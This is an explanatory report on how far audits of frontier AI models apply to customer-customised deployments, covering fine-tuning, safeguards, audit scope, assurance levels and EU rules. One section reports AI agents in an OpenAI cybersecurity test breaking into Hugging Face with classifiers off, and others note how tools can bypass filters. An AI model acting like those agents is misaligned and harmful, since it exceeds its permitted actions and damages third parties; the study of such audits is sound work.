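# How far an audit of a frontier AI model covers versions customised for individual customers

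## What an audit examines and what customers run

In an AI audit, an independent party systematically examines evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, and states a conclusion. Some audits concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models sold by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The auditor usually examines one model version, meaning a fixed set of weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds) released under one name and date. Customers seldom run that version unchanged. A bank or a hospital adds its own instructions, connects the model to its own records, and sometimes loosens a safeguard or trains the model further. The result is a deployment, the model as one customer runs it. Whether the auditor's conclusion holds for a deployment depends on what the customer changed.

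An audit is broader than an evaluation, though people often use the two words as synonyms. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software or how often it refuses to help a stranger exploit one. An auditor uses the results as one source of evidence among several. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) also lists safety policies, staff interviews, incident records and system logs. The auditor then has to commit to a conclusion based on all of this evidence.

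Much of the outside scrutiny AI developers now commission falls between a test and an audit. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes experts who rerun a developer's tests, check whether a test measures what it should, or review the whole argument from results to safety claim. Others use their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. The report leaves out broader auditing, but its remarks on rerunning tests are relevant to the problem of versions. Outsiders may need a near-identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, which is often hard to get. They may even need the exact prompts, because minor changes in wording can shift the result.

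An auditor can also look at different levels. Gomez and colleagues write about auditors inside the company, but their division serves outsiders equally well:

- At the model level, the auditor checks the model's behaviour and hidden capabilities, and whether the classifiers that screen for harmful output work.
- At the system level, the auditor checks the machinery around the model, such as access controls, logging, abuse monitoring and incident response.
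- At the governance level, the auditor checks who decides on a release, who can stop one, and how warnings reach the board.

Gomez and colleagues expect model-level conclusions to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways around a model's training. They expect governance-level conclusions to last longest. But a governance audit can establish that a provider reviews each request for looser safeguards without showing how the model responds once the provider has granted one. Miles Brundage and others propose frontier AI audits that cover a company's safety and security practices as well as its models.

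### The layers between the weights and the user

A user who types a question into a bank's chat window reaches the weights through several layers, and different parties control them.

| Layer | What it does | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | The provider; anyone at all, if the provider publishes them |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of trained numbers to the weights | The customer, where the provider offers tuning |
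| System prompt | Gives standing instructions before the user's messages | The customer |
| Tools and retrieved data | Let the model act and read documents | The customer, and whoever writes the documents |
| Filters | Block or flag inputs and outputs | The provider; the customer, within the provider's limits |
| Monitoring | Records use and detects abuse | The provider or cloud host; the customer can add its own |
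| Hosting | Runs the model and routes requests to it | The provider or a cloud company; the customer, for published weights |

A configured variant is a deployment that keeps the audited weights but differs in its instructions, tools, data sources or safeguards. A fine-tuned variant is a deployment with weights changed by further training. The parent model is the audited version on which either variant is based.

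The system prompt is the easiest layer to change and can be hard for an auditor to collect. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 30 November 2026 as the end date for reusable prompts, which developers had stored as named objects on OpenAI's platform, and told developers to move the text into their own application code. OpenAI still receives the instructions with each request, but the customer now holds any organised catalogue of them.

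Customers can change the settings of some tools and filters or turn them off. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for October 2026 describe a tool that lets a model operate a computer. Developers can override individual rules on when the model must ask a person to confirm an action, such as those for financial transactions. Administrators can make guardrails compulsory across an organisation. Customers can also turn off a setting that checks an agent's actions against what the user intended, though Google Cloud warns that this weakens protection against indirect prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in material that the model reads. Google's request logging is optional too, and it records the model, the token counts and any error codes but not the prompts or responses, so an auditor can't use those logs to learn what a deployment was asked to do.

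Some customers get looser safeguards by arrangement. Since September 2026, verified organisations on Google's cloud have been able to use certain Claude models for defensive security work without the default dual-use restrictions, which limit requests that could help attackers as well as defenders. Google also sells security variants of its own Gemini models to approved customers. The variants' names do not show which layer differs. Google describes Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber as a "post-training version", which points to different weights, but describes Gemini 4 Argon Cyber Permissive only as a version of Argon for defensive use, so an auditor would have to ask what was changed.

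Even hosting can affect which model answers a request. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* model card, a customer whose request the model refuses can retry it on Claude Opus 5 or Claude Opus 4.8, at a reduced charge for the part of the conversation already processed. If a customer's product does this, its users may get an answer from a different model than the one they believe they are using.

### How customers change the weights

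In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies example inputs paired with the outputs it wants. Training compares the model's predictions with those outputs and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples and lets the customer set the number of passes through the data and the size of each adjustment. In December 2025 the upper limit for Gemini 2.5 Flash was ten million text examples, so "fine-tuned" can describe jobs that differ in size by a factor of 100,000. Customers use the method for fixed formats, classification and house style. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* quotes a customer who reported a 73% increase in positive feedback on its agents' responses, though this is a testimonial rather than a controlled test. Tuning can also lead customers to change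 the model's configuration. Supervised tuning leaves out the model's intermediate reasoning, so Google Cloud suggested running tuned models with that reasoning off or at its lowest setting.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies prompts and a scoring rule, and does not have to write example answers. In Google's service, the model produces several responses to each prompt, the rule scores each one between −1 and 1, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Google Cloud allows up to 16 such rules with different weightings. A rule can match the response against a reference answer, have a Gemini model judge it, run the customer's Python code on it, or send it to an endpoint that the customer has built. A few dozen prompts may be enough. An auditor can read a supervised training file and see what the customer taught the model, but the prompts in a reinforcement job show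 much less, because what the model learns depends on the scoring code.

Either method can be used with an adapter. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while adapter training leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, training learns two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), and the model then uses W + BA in place of W. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers against 16.8 million in W, or about 0.4%. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* recommends LoRA because it costs less and needs less data, but rates full fine-tuning higher for potential quality. A deployment with an adapter counts as a fine-tuned variant, even though the audited weights are unchanged and comparing those files alone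 would show no difference. A small adapter does not necessarily have a small effect on safety.

Customers can also apply these methods one after another. Google's continuous tuning lets them further train a model they have already tuned, using more examples or reinforcement learning, so a variant may be several rounds of training removed from its parent model.

### Which models customers can fine-tune

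In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, tabulated what eight of them offered. Among the companies that kept their flagship's weights private, most of the tunable models were older or smaller ones. Google was the exception, since customers could tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, the flagship in the table. A year later the providers' own documentation gives this picture:

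| Provider | Tunable in November 2025 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon's cloud | Claude 3 Haiku still on AWS's list in July 2026 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, 4.1 mini and 4.1 nano (supervised); o4-mini (reinforcement) | Closed to new customers; last training jobs in January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; 2.5 Flash, Flash-Lite and Pro | Supervised tuning added for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash and 3.8 Flash |

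OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning. Since 7 May 2026 organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start, and since 2 July the others have needed to show recent use of a fine-tuned model. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on 6 January 2027. On 14 January it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including customers' fine-tuned versions. It scheduled o4-mini and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano to shut down in October 2026. GPT-5 seems never to have been available for fine-tuning. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer complained that only GPT-4.1 variants and o4-mini were on offer, which matches the Institute's table. These dates apply to OpenAI's own platform, and customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud, which also sells OpenAI models, would have to check the terms there.

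Google, by contrast, opened Gemini 3.8 Flash to supervised tuning on 20 November 2026, eleven weeks after the model's general release. But its launch notes for the Gemini 4 models, from Argon in October to Neon in November, list tools, caching and security variants and do not mention tuning.

There is less evidence on Anthropic. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced the general availability of fine-tuning for what was then Anthropic's most compact model. AWS still listed that model in July 2026, alongside Amazon's own Nova and Titan families, but may have opened a newer Claude model to tuning since then.

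Anyone with the hardware can retrain published weights without the developer knowing. In the Institute's table, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their flagship models without tamper-resistant safeguards. Cloud companies make retraining easier. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) describes a service that lets customers retrain OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several Qwen and DeepSeek models without managing servers.

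Customers now customise closed flagship models mainly by configuring them with prompts, tools, data and, for a few approved organisations, looser safeguards. Fine-tuning is still available for closed models in the tier below and for models with published weights.

### The uniformity assumption and a provider with 2,000 deployments

When an auditor finds a model version safe in some respect, readers will naturally apply the finding to any product that carries that version's name. This assumes that everyone using a version name gets the same weights, instructions and safeguards, which is called the uniformity assumption.

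The assumption is attractive because, if it held, the results of one test would apply to millions of users. Gomez and colleagues value model-level audits because their effects "propagate across deployments". They also consider such audits expensive and dependent on scarce specialists, and the Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can do rigorous work on frontier models. Customers would also not have to show their prompts or training data to an outside auditor.

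A hypothetical provider has one audited version of its model and 2,000 customised deployments. In 1,700 of them, customers have changed only the prompts and tools. A typical example is a retailer's help desk with access to the order database. Another 280 are fine-tuned, such as an insurer's model trained on the company's claims letters. The remaining 20 use the audited version's weights with relaxed safeguards, for customers such as security firms.

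Two thousand is a modest number. OpenAI reported in April 2024 that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through its service since it opened in August 2023.

Taken literally, the uniformity assumption fails for all 2,000 of this provider's customers, because each has changed something. If it concerns only the weights, it holds for 1,720 deployments, or 86%. But that figure counts deployments, not users, and the retailer's help desk might serve more users than all 280 fine-tuned variants together. These proportions fit a provider whose audited model can be fine-tuned, as Gemini 3.8 Flash can. At a provider whose flagship model customers cannot fine-tune, the 280 would shrink towards zero, while the other groups, of 1,700 and 20, would remain.

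## Deciding which findings carry over, and writing the scope statement

A customer's changes to a model can invalidate one audit finding and leave another intact. When the retailer in the example connects the model to its order database, the provider's access controls still protect the weights, but the refusal rate the auditor measured may no longer be accurate. The auditor therefore has to decide which findings carry over to each group of deployments, and state them precisely enough for a customer to rely on.

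A finding carries over if the customer hasn't changed anything it depends on. To check this, the auditor lists the layers that were part of the test, such as the system prompt, tools and filters, and compares the list with what the customer changed. A weakness the auditor found carries over more reliably than a failure to find one. If the auditor coaxed dangerous instructions out of the model, the weakness probably survives a change of prompt, and customers should assume it does until someone tests it. If the auditor found no way to get such instructions, the finding depends on everything the auditor tried, and one new tool may open a route the auditor never saw. The table below covers cases where the auditor found no weakness.

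| Kind of finding | 1,700 with new prompts and tools | 280 fine-tuned | 20 with relaxed safeguards | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company governance is sound | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over | The provider changes its procedures, or customers start taking decisions that the provider used to take |
| The weights are secure | Carries over | Carries over for the parent model's weights | Carries over | Someone copies the weights to another host |
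| Dangerous capability stays below a limit | Carries over if the auditor tested with equally strong tools | Needs a new test | Carries over if the auditor tested without safeguards and with equally strong tools | Stronger tools, or further training |
| The model refuses harmful requests | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Needs a new test | Almost any change, including a new system prompt |
| Filters block harmful text | Carries over where the same filter sees all the text | Needs a check on the variant's own output | Fails where the customer has loosened the filter | A different filter or threshold, or text that bypasses it |

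These entries are based on reasoning about what each finding depends on, not on measurements. The same is true of Gomez and colleagues' ratings of how fast audit conclusions go out of date. They expect an audit that combines the model, system and governance levels to hold up well, because a control at one level can make up for a failure at another.

An audit might find that a committee reviews every request for relaxed safeguards. This governance finding applies to all 2,000 deployments because it describes how the provider works. It would stop applying if the provider added a settings page where customers could relax the safeguards themselves, because the committee would no longer review those changes.

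Whether a finding about weight security carries over depends on where the customised weights are stored. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, mention custom weights that a developer transfers to a customer's own data centre. An inspection of the developer's servers then provides no evidence about the security of the customer's copy. A thief who takes the weights can also run them without the developer's filters, so a security failure can invalidate the audit's finding about those filters as well.

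The limit on dangerous capability is the most useful of the technical findings, because it can still hold when safeguards are removed. Auditors measure it by removing the safeguards themselves. Brundage and colleagues recommend testing without guardrails, for instance on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which complies with requests that the released version would refuse. If the model can't carry out an attack with no filter on, a customer who switches off a filter has not made that attack possible. But the 20 deployments with relaxed safeguards include security firms, which may connect the model to vulnerability scanners and debuggers. If the auditor tested without such tools, the limit may be too low for those customers. Further training can also raise the limit, so the finding does not carry over to the 280 fine-tuned variants without a test.

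A measured limit also depends on how hard the auditor tried to reach it, and by what methods. Three weeks of simple prompting shows only what the model does under those conditions, and a determined customer with a better set-up may get more out of the same weights.

A refusal rate is an average over one set of requests under one configuration. A new system prompt may raise or lower it, and the auditor can't tell which from the prompt alone. All 2,000 of the provider's customers have changed something, so the measured rate doesn't strictly apply to any of their deployments. Customers can still use it as a baseline for comparing their own results.

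Filters work on text and do not depend directly on the weights, so the filter finding is more likely to carry over than the refusal finding, provided that the text still passes through the filter. Tools can create ways around it. A document that the model retrieves from a database may bypass the input filter, and the model may send a command to another program without producing any text for the output filter to check. Fine-tuning raises a different problem, because the insurer's variant may write in claims codes that the auditor never ran through the filter.

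### Effects that come from combinations

Checking each layer separately can miss problems that arise only when the layers work together. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, illustrate this with an imagined chatbot that a company offers its employees for mental health support. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, and an outside classification service labels the case a crisis. The company's server then passes a crisis plan to the language model, which writes a reply to match. The employee, who had mentioned a moment of stress, ends up with a formal report on file. An auditor who tested only the language model would find that it responded sensibly to the plan it was given.

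Neumann and Singh attribute part of the difficulty to the fact that the model's developer, the application's developer and the user each manage some components and usually see only those. They want auditors to study how the components interact as well as the components themselves. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often such failures happen. Auditors still have reason to be careful with the table above, because two findings may each carry over while a claim that depends on both together does not.

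### The case for auditing upstream

Brundage and colleagues deliberately place audits "upstream", with the companies that build frontier models, and consider only developers that keep their weights private. The auditors they propose would have deep access to non-public information.

Their main argument is that one improvement to a frontier model benefits many applications built on it, and that the developer controls the basic nature of the model's capabilities and behaviour. They add that an audit of a downstream company can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the model the company builds on. An auditor who examines the retailer's help desk, for example, can't see how the provider tested or secured the weights.

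Cost is also a reason not to audit every deployment separately. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that even their lightest kind of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the lower figure, auditing all 2,000 deployments would cost $600 million.

But an upstream audit does not cover the changes customers make. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer if it trains models from scratch or significantly extends a model's capabilities, whether through further training or major new features such as tool use. They do not discuss audits of companies that merely deploy or integrate someone else's model. In a footnote, they add that hosting a service on which customers fine-tune pre-trained models themselves does not make a company a developer. A cloud company that offers such a service for published models would therefore fall outside their proposal,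 at least for that activity.

The hypothetical provider is still a developer, because it trained the parent model. The 280 fine-tuned variants are harder to place. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors not to overlook "fine-tunes for specific customers", which clearly applies to variants that a developer makes to order. When customers do the training, the hosting footnote suggests that responsibility lies elsewhere, and a customer that adds a house style to its letters has hardly extended the model's capabilities. Such a variant can end up with no audited developer behind its final training step. (Regulators draw their own line between a modified model and a new one, and it need not match this one.)

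To fill the gap, Brundage and colleagues propose a layered approach that combines frontier audits with sector-specific risk management and assessments of individual deployments in high-risk settings. For a hospital using the provider's model, the frontier auditor would examine the weights and the provider's practices, health-sector rules would govern clinical use, and a separate assessor would test the hospital's configuration. That assessor can avoid much work by accepting the frontier auditor's findings, but only if the frontier auditor has recorded what those findings depend on.

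### Abstraction errors and levels of assurance

An auditor can be right about everything examined and still lead readers to a wrong conclusion. This happens when someone treats part of a system, or a simplified version of it, as enough to judge the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four forms of it.

- Portfolio blindness means examining the most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one goes unexamined. An auditor of the hypothetical provider would make this error by testing the standard version and never asking about the 20 deployments with relaxed safeguards.
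- Configuration drift means that the weights stay the same while prompts, filters, tools or routing differ from those in the test. It can happen before the auditor signs the report or at any time afterwards.
- Non-compositional safety means that parts which are safe alone become unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still cause harm when a program chains many of its actions together.
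- Boundary mismatch means finding strong security at one boundary while a weaker one protects the most valuable assets. A company may guard its public service well and leave its stored weights exposed.

They propose auditing the company as a whole, including its computing hardware and decision-making. This would help with the 20 relaxed deployments, because the provider approved them and should have records. It would help less with the 1,700, whose prompts and tools may exist only in the customers' own code. Even with full access to the provider, an auditor could not see what a retailer will connect next month.

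Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit. In the table, white-box access means the auditor can inspect a model's weights and internal workings, and grey-box access means the auditor can inspect them only in part.

| Level | Duration and access | Estimated cost | What the auditor may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
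| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with safety classifiers on or off; some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Capabilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; grey-box access to key systems; decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
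| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models; continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet discovered |

Only AAL-1 was achievable when the proposal was published in January 2026. The proposal predicted that AAL-2 would become feasible in early to mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if significant investment began soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

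The levels measure confidence, and a high level does not by itself mean that an audit covers more deployments. An AAL-1 auditor can switch off the safety classifiers and so learn something about the 20 relaxed deployments, but the conclusion applies to one system. An AAL-2 auditor checks that the audited model is the one the company actually deploys, but assumes that the sampled systems represent the others. Starting at AAL-3, all of the company's activities are in scope by default, but these do not include its customers' own activities. A reader who sees "AAL-2" on a report must therefore look elsewhere in it to learn which deployments the conclusion covers.

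### How narrow a scope can be

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research then went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses the investigation as an example of limited authority. According to the paper, the three researchers had six days and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

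METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the same limits and explains how they came about. OpenAI had planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, but it invited them back twice, first to clarify how it had assembled the data and then to address gaps they had pointed out. The number of agent transcripts available to them grew from about 285 to about 1,300. Six of the seven questions closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had shut down the main model after the incident and said that its own researchers could not query it either.

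The right to redact was also slightly narrower than Goyal and colleagues suggest. OpenAI had agreed from the start that METR could give a general description of the engagement's scope and terms. For everything else, METR negotiated wording to describe the redactions, and declared that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report said so. The agreement on scope matters most to readers, because they can judge a redacted finding more easily when they know the limits of the inquiry.

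Even the dates in a scope statement need care. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI had limited the scope to the week of the attack. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July (18 days), but nearly all the transcripts its team reviewed date from 7 July or later. The newspaper therefore misstated the formal scope, though its description roughly fits the transcripts reviewed.

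METR says it did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, whether the planned fixes were adequate or how training had produced the behaviour. Shortly before, it had called for a much broader investigation, in which outside experts could run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In this investigation, the team could run the lesser of the two models involved but not the main one, and questions about training were outside its scope.

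The scope also limits what OpenAI's customers can learn from the findings. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use, but OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity classifiers for the test. METR thought the classifiers would likely have blocked many of the agents' actions, but its scope did not include whether they would have prevented the attack. A company running Sol with the classifiers on therefore can't tell from the report whether its own deployment would behave like these agents. The company can see this limit because METR recorded which models were running and which safeguards were off.

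### Certifying one configuration, and approving changes in advance

Makers of security products have long dealt with customers who want to apply a certificate to more than it covers. Many of these makers use the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international standard for independent security evaluation. The product under evaluation is called the Target of Evaluation. Secura's *Common Criteria for Software and Embedded Products* explains that a Security Target sets out the security needs for that specific product, while a Protection Profile does so for a whole type of product.

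The evaluators examine the product in a specified set-up, the evaluated configuration. The software company Delinea warns in its documentation for a password vault that certification validates no security claims for use outside that configuration or environment. According to CC Users Forum's *What happens when a certified product changes?*, a certificate for version 1.0 of a product does not apply even to version 1.0.1. Vendors therefore tell customers how to set up the certified version. Illumio's *About the Common Criteria Guide*, for example, applies only to release 24.2.20 of the company's software.

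The scheme has a procedure for changes called Assurance Continuity. The vendor typically submits an analysis of what it changed and how the change affects security. If the certification body considers the effect minor, it extends the certificate to the new version. Otherwise, the product is evaluated again. In draft text for the standard, ISO/IEC also advises buyers to check whether the properties and methods in the evaluation suit their own situation.

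Under a literal reading of the Common Criteria rule, none of the hypothetical provider's 2,000 deployments would have a certificate. This would be accurate but of little use, since customers buy the model to adapt it. The provider could instead publish an evaluated configuration that some customers would adopt, with fixed filters, a list of permitted tools and a system prompt with marked spaces for the customer's own text. A hospital might accept those restrictions in exchange for findings it could rely on, while the retailer might prefer to customise the model freely. The auditor would have to test a range of text in the marked spaces, because it could still change how the model behaves.

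Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes to a medical device in advance, by approving a predetermined change control plan together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled software, the manufacturer should use the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without new applications, provided it follows the agreed method. Other significant changes may still need a new application.

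Suppose a company sells software that detects fractures in X-ray images and wants to retrain it later on images from new scanners. The plan could specify what images the company will collect, how it will keep test images out of the training data, and how many fractures the retrained software must find before release. The company can then use this method each time it retrains the software, after a single FDA review.

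An AI auditor could borrow this idea for frequent, predictable customisations, such as adding a read-only database. It is harder to apply to fine-tuning. A medical device has a stated intended use, against which the manufacturer can test each change, but a general-purpose model has no single intended use. The manufacturer also makes the changes itself, whereas an AI provider would have to get hundreds of customers to follow the plan. An auditor who approves a type of change in advance should therefore make the provider responsible for running the tests and stopping any deployment that fails them.

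### Conditions that keep a conclusion valid

Brundage and colleagues apply similar thinking to the whole audit. They want each conclusion to come with validity conditions, facts that must remain true for it to hold, such as the model version, the safety configuration and the way the model reaches users. When a condition fails, the conclusion should lapse or drop to a lower status until someone reviews it. They cite aviation, where an organisation must seek an amendment to its certificate if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

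An auditor might match the frequency of checks to the speed of change by examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing a model when the company releases it or after a serious incident, and using automated monitoring for configurations that can change on any day. For the hypothetical provider, monitoring could raise an alert when a customer's deployment starts using a new tool. This would require access to the provider's records of tool connections, and it might miss a tool that the customer runs entirely within its own software.

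Brundage and colleagues point out that AI auditors, unlike financial auditors, have no agreed thresholds for what counts as material, so it is still unsettled which changes to a model matter. Suspending a conclusion every time a prompt was edited would leave the report permanently suspended, given the 1,700 configured variants, and Brundage and colleagues caution against over-reaction. But if only new weights counted, a customer could remove every filter without affecting the conclusion. A workable rule is to tie each finding to the conditions it depends on, so that a new prompt affects the finding on refusals but not the one on weight security.

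The auditor should also record how much access each finding depended on, because the same access may be enough for one conclusion but too little for another. Goyal and colleagues showed this by training small neural networks to act as auditors, while varying their access to a model's internals, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. When the networks estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access. When they tried to detect whether a developer had secretly substituted the model's answer to a different input, the depth of access was decisive. A general statement such as "the auditor had API access" is therefore not enough to show how well each finding is supported. Both experiments used small classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so the results don't show how much access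 an audit of a frontier model needs.

### A specimen scope statement

Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to report the risks they assessed, anything they excluded and why, the limitations of the work and the level of assurance. The example below also lists the deployments each conclusion covers. Its names, dates and results are invented.

> **Subject.** We examined the version of Model A released on 3 August 2026, which the provider runs on its own servers. We worked from 1 September to 27 November 2026 at AI Assurance Level 2, and assessed misuse for cyberattacks and the security of the weights. The provider had 2,000 customised deployments on the last day of our work.
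>
> **Configurations.** We tested refusals and filters with the provider's default system prompt and standard filters. We tested capabilities with all filters off, on both the released version and a second version that the provider had trained not to refuse. For the capability tests, we gave the model web search, code execution and a database, and up to eight hours for each task.
>
> **Conclusion 1, governance.** The provider followed its written procedure when it relaxed safeguards for 20 customers. We read all 20 decision records. This conclusion covers the procedure, not the behaviour of those deployments.
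>
> **Conclusion 2, weight security.** We found no serious weakness in the controls that protect the parent model's weights on the provider's servers. This conclusion covers those weights in any deployment that uses them on these servers, but not the customers' adapters or training data.
>
> **Conclusion 3, capability.** We found no evidence that the model can break into a well-defended company network without expert help. This conclusion covers any of the 1,700 deployments with changed prompts and tools, and any of the 20 with relaxed safeguards, if its tools and working time do not exceed those in our tests. It does not cover the 280 fine-tuned variants.
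>
> **Conclusion 4, refusals.** The model refused 970 of the 1,000 harmful requests in our test set. This conclusion covers only the default configuration, and therefore none of the 2,000 deployments.
>
> **Conclusion 5, filters.** The standard filters blocked 940 of 1,000 harmful texts in English. This conclusion covers any of the 1,700 deployments in which all text to and from the model passes through those filters.
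>
> **Exclusions.** We did not read customers' system prompts or training data, because the provider's contracts do not allow it to share them. We did not have time to test any customer's deployment directly. We did not assess biological or chemical risks, emotional dependence on the model, or filter performance in languages other than English.
>
> **Validity conditions.** Our conclusions depend on the provider continuing to serve the same weights under this version name, keep them on the servers we inspected, run the same filters at the same thresholds and follow the same procedure for relaxing safeguards. Each conclusion lapses if any condition it depends on fails. All of them lapse on 31 May 2027 unless we renew them.
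>
> **Planned changes.** A customer may add a read-only database without affecting conclusion 3. The provider may update the standard filters without suspending conclusion 5 if it first reruns our filter tests, the new filters block at least 940 of the 1,000 texts, and it sends us the results before release.

Conclusion 3 depends partly on tests of a second set of weights, trained not to refuse. That training can change other things about the model, so the auditor also ran the capability tests on the released version. The auditor writes "no evidence that the model can" rather than "the model cannot" because nobody can try every possible approach. The auditor also gives a reason for each exclusion so that the customer knows how to respond. If time ran out, the customer can pay for more, but if access was refused, it may have to renegotiate a contract.

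The scope statement should also list the events that suspend a conclusion. Otherwise the provider and the auditor would have to agree on them after a change, when the provider has a commercial reason to call the change small.

| Event | Conclusion suspended | Re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| The provider serves different weights under the same version name | 2, 3, 4 and 5, for every deployment that receives them | Check where the new weights are stored; repeat the capability, refusal and filter tests |
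| The provider changes the filters outside the planned-change terms | 5 | Repeat the filter tests and add texts aimed at the new filter |
| A customer adds a tool more powerful than those in the test | 3, for that deployment | Repeat the capability tests with the tool connected |
| A customer fine-tunes a deployment that had the parent's weights | 3 and 5, for that deployment | Assess it as a fine-tuned variant |
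| The provider lets a customer host the weights itself | 2, and 5 if the filters do not move with them, for that deployment | Inspect the new host and find out which safeguards run there |
| The provider lets customers relax safeguards without its review | 1 | Read the new procedure and examine decisions made under it |
| A serious incident occurs, or someone publishes a way around the filters | Any conclusion that the new evidence contradicts | Find the cause, then repeat the tests it calls into question |

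A stronger tool, a fine-tuning job or a move to a customer's own servers affects only that customer's deployment, so the audit report still holds for the others. The suspension works only if somebody notices the event. The provider can report its own changes to weights and filters, and will usually know when a customer starts a fine-tuning job on its service. For tools that customers run themselves, the provider would need a contract term requiring them to report changes. The auditor can't verify every report across 2,000 deployments, so it would check a sample.

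Most readers will probably see only a summary. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish one and that the auditor confirm it is fair. The provider is likely to want to quote the 970 refusals out of 1,000. Unless the same sentence says that this figure applies to none of the 2,000 deployments, the retailer will reasonably assume that the figure describes the help desk.

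## When rules require a separate assessment of a customised model

An auditor can leave a customer's version of a model out of an audit, but the law may still require someone to assess that version. Laws differ on which changes matter. The EU's rules for AI models depend mainly on how much computing power a customer used for retraining, while its rules for high-risk uses depend on what the customer does with the product. New York City's law on hiring tools depends on whose data the auditor analysed.

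### How the EU treats a modified model

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models and for the systems that companies build with them. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", which broadly means that it is among the most capable, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

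Under the Act, a customer's changes can turn a model into a new one, but the Act does not specify when this happens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a working answer, which depends first on who made the change.

Under the law, a model remains the same model if its original provider develops it further or has someone else do so on its behalf. Its lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general capabilities, and includes everything the provider does to it afterwards, even after release. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, this means that a provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model.

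A "model" in this legal sense can include more than one version. If the hypothetical provider trained a special edition for a bank, the Commission would treat it as part of the same model, even though an auditor would find two sets of weights. The provider would still have to keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, continue assessing that risk throughout the lifecycle, with more thorough checks at intervals and before key decisions. This lifecycle rule makes the provider responsible for the bank's edition but does not establish that earlier test results apply to that edition.

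The rules differ for a downstream modifier, a party other than the original provider that changes the model, such as an insurer that retrains published weights. According to the European Commission, the insurer becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than one third of the computing power used to train the original.

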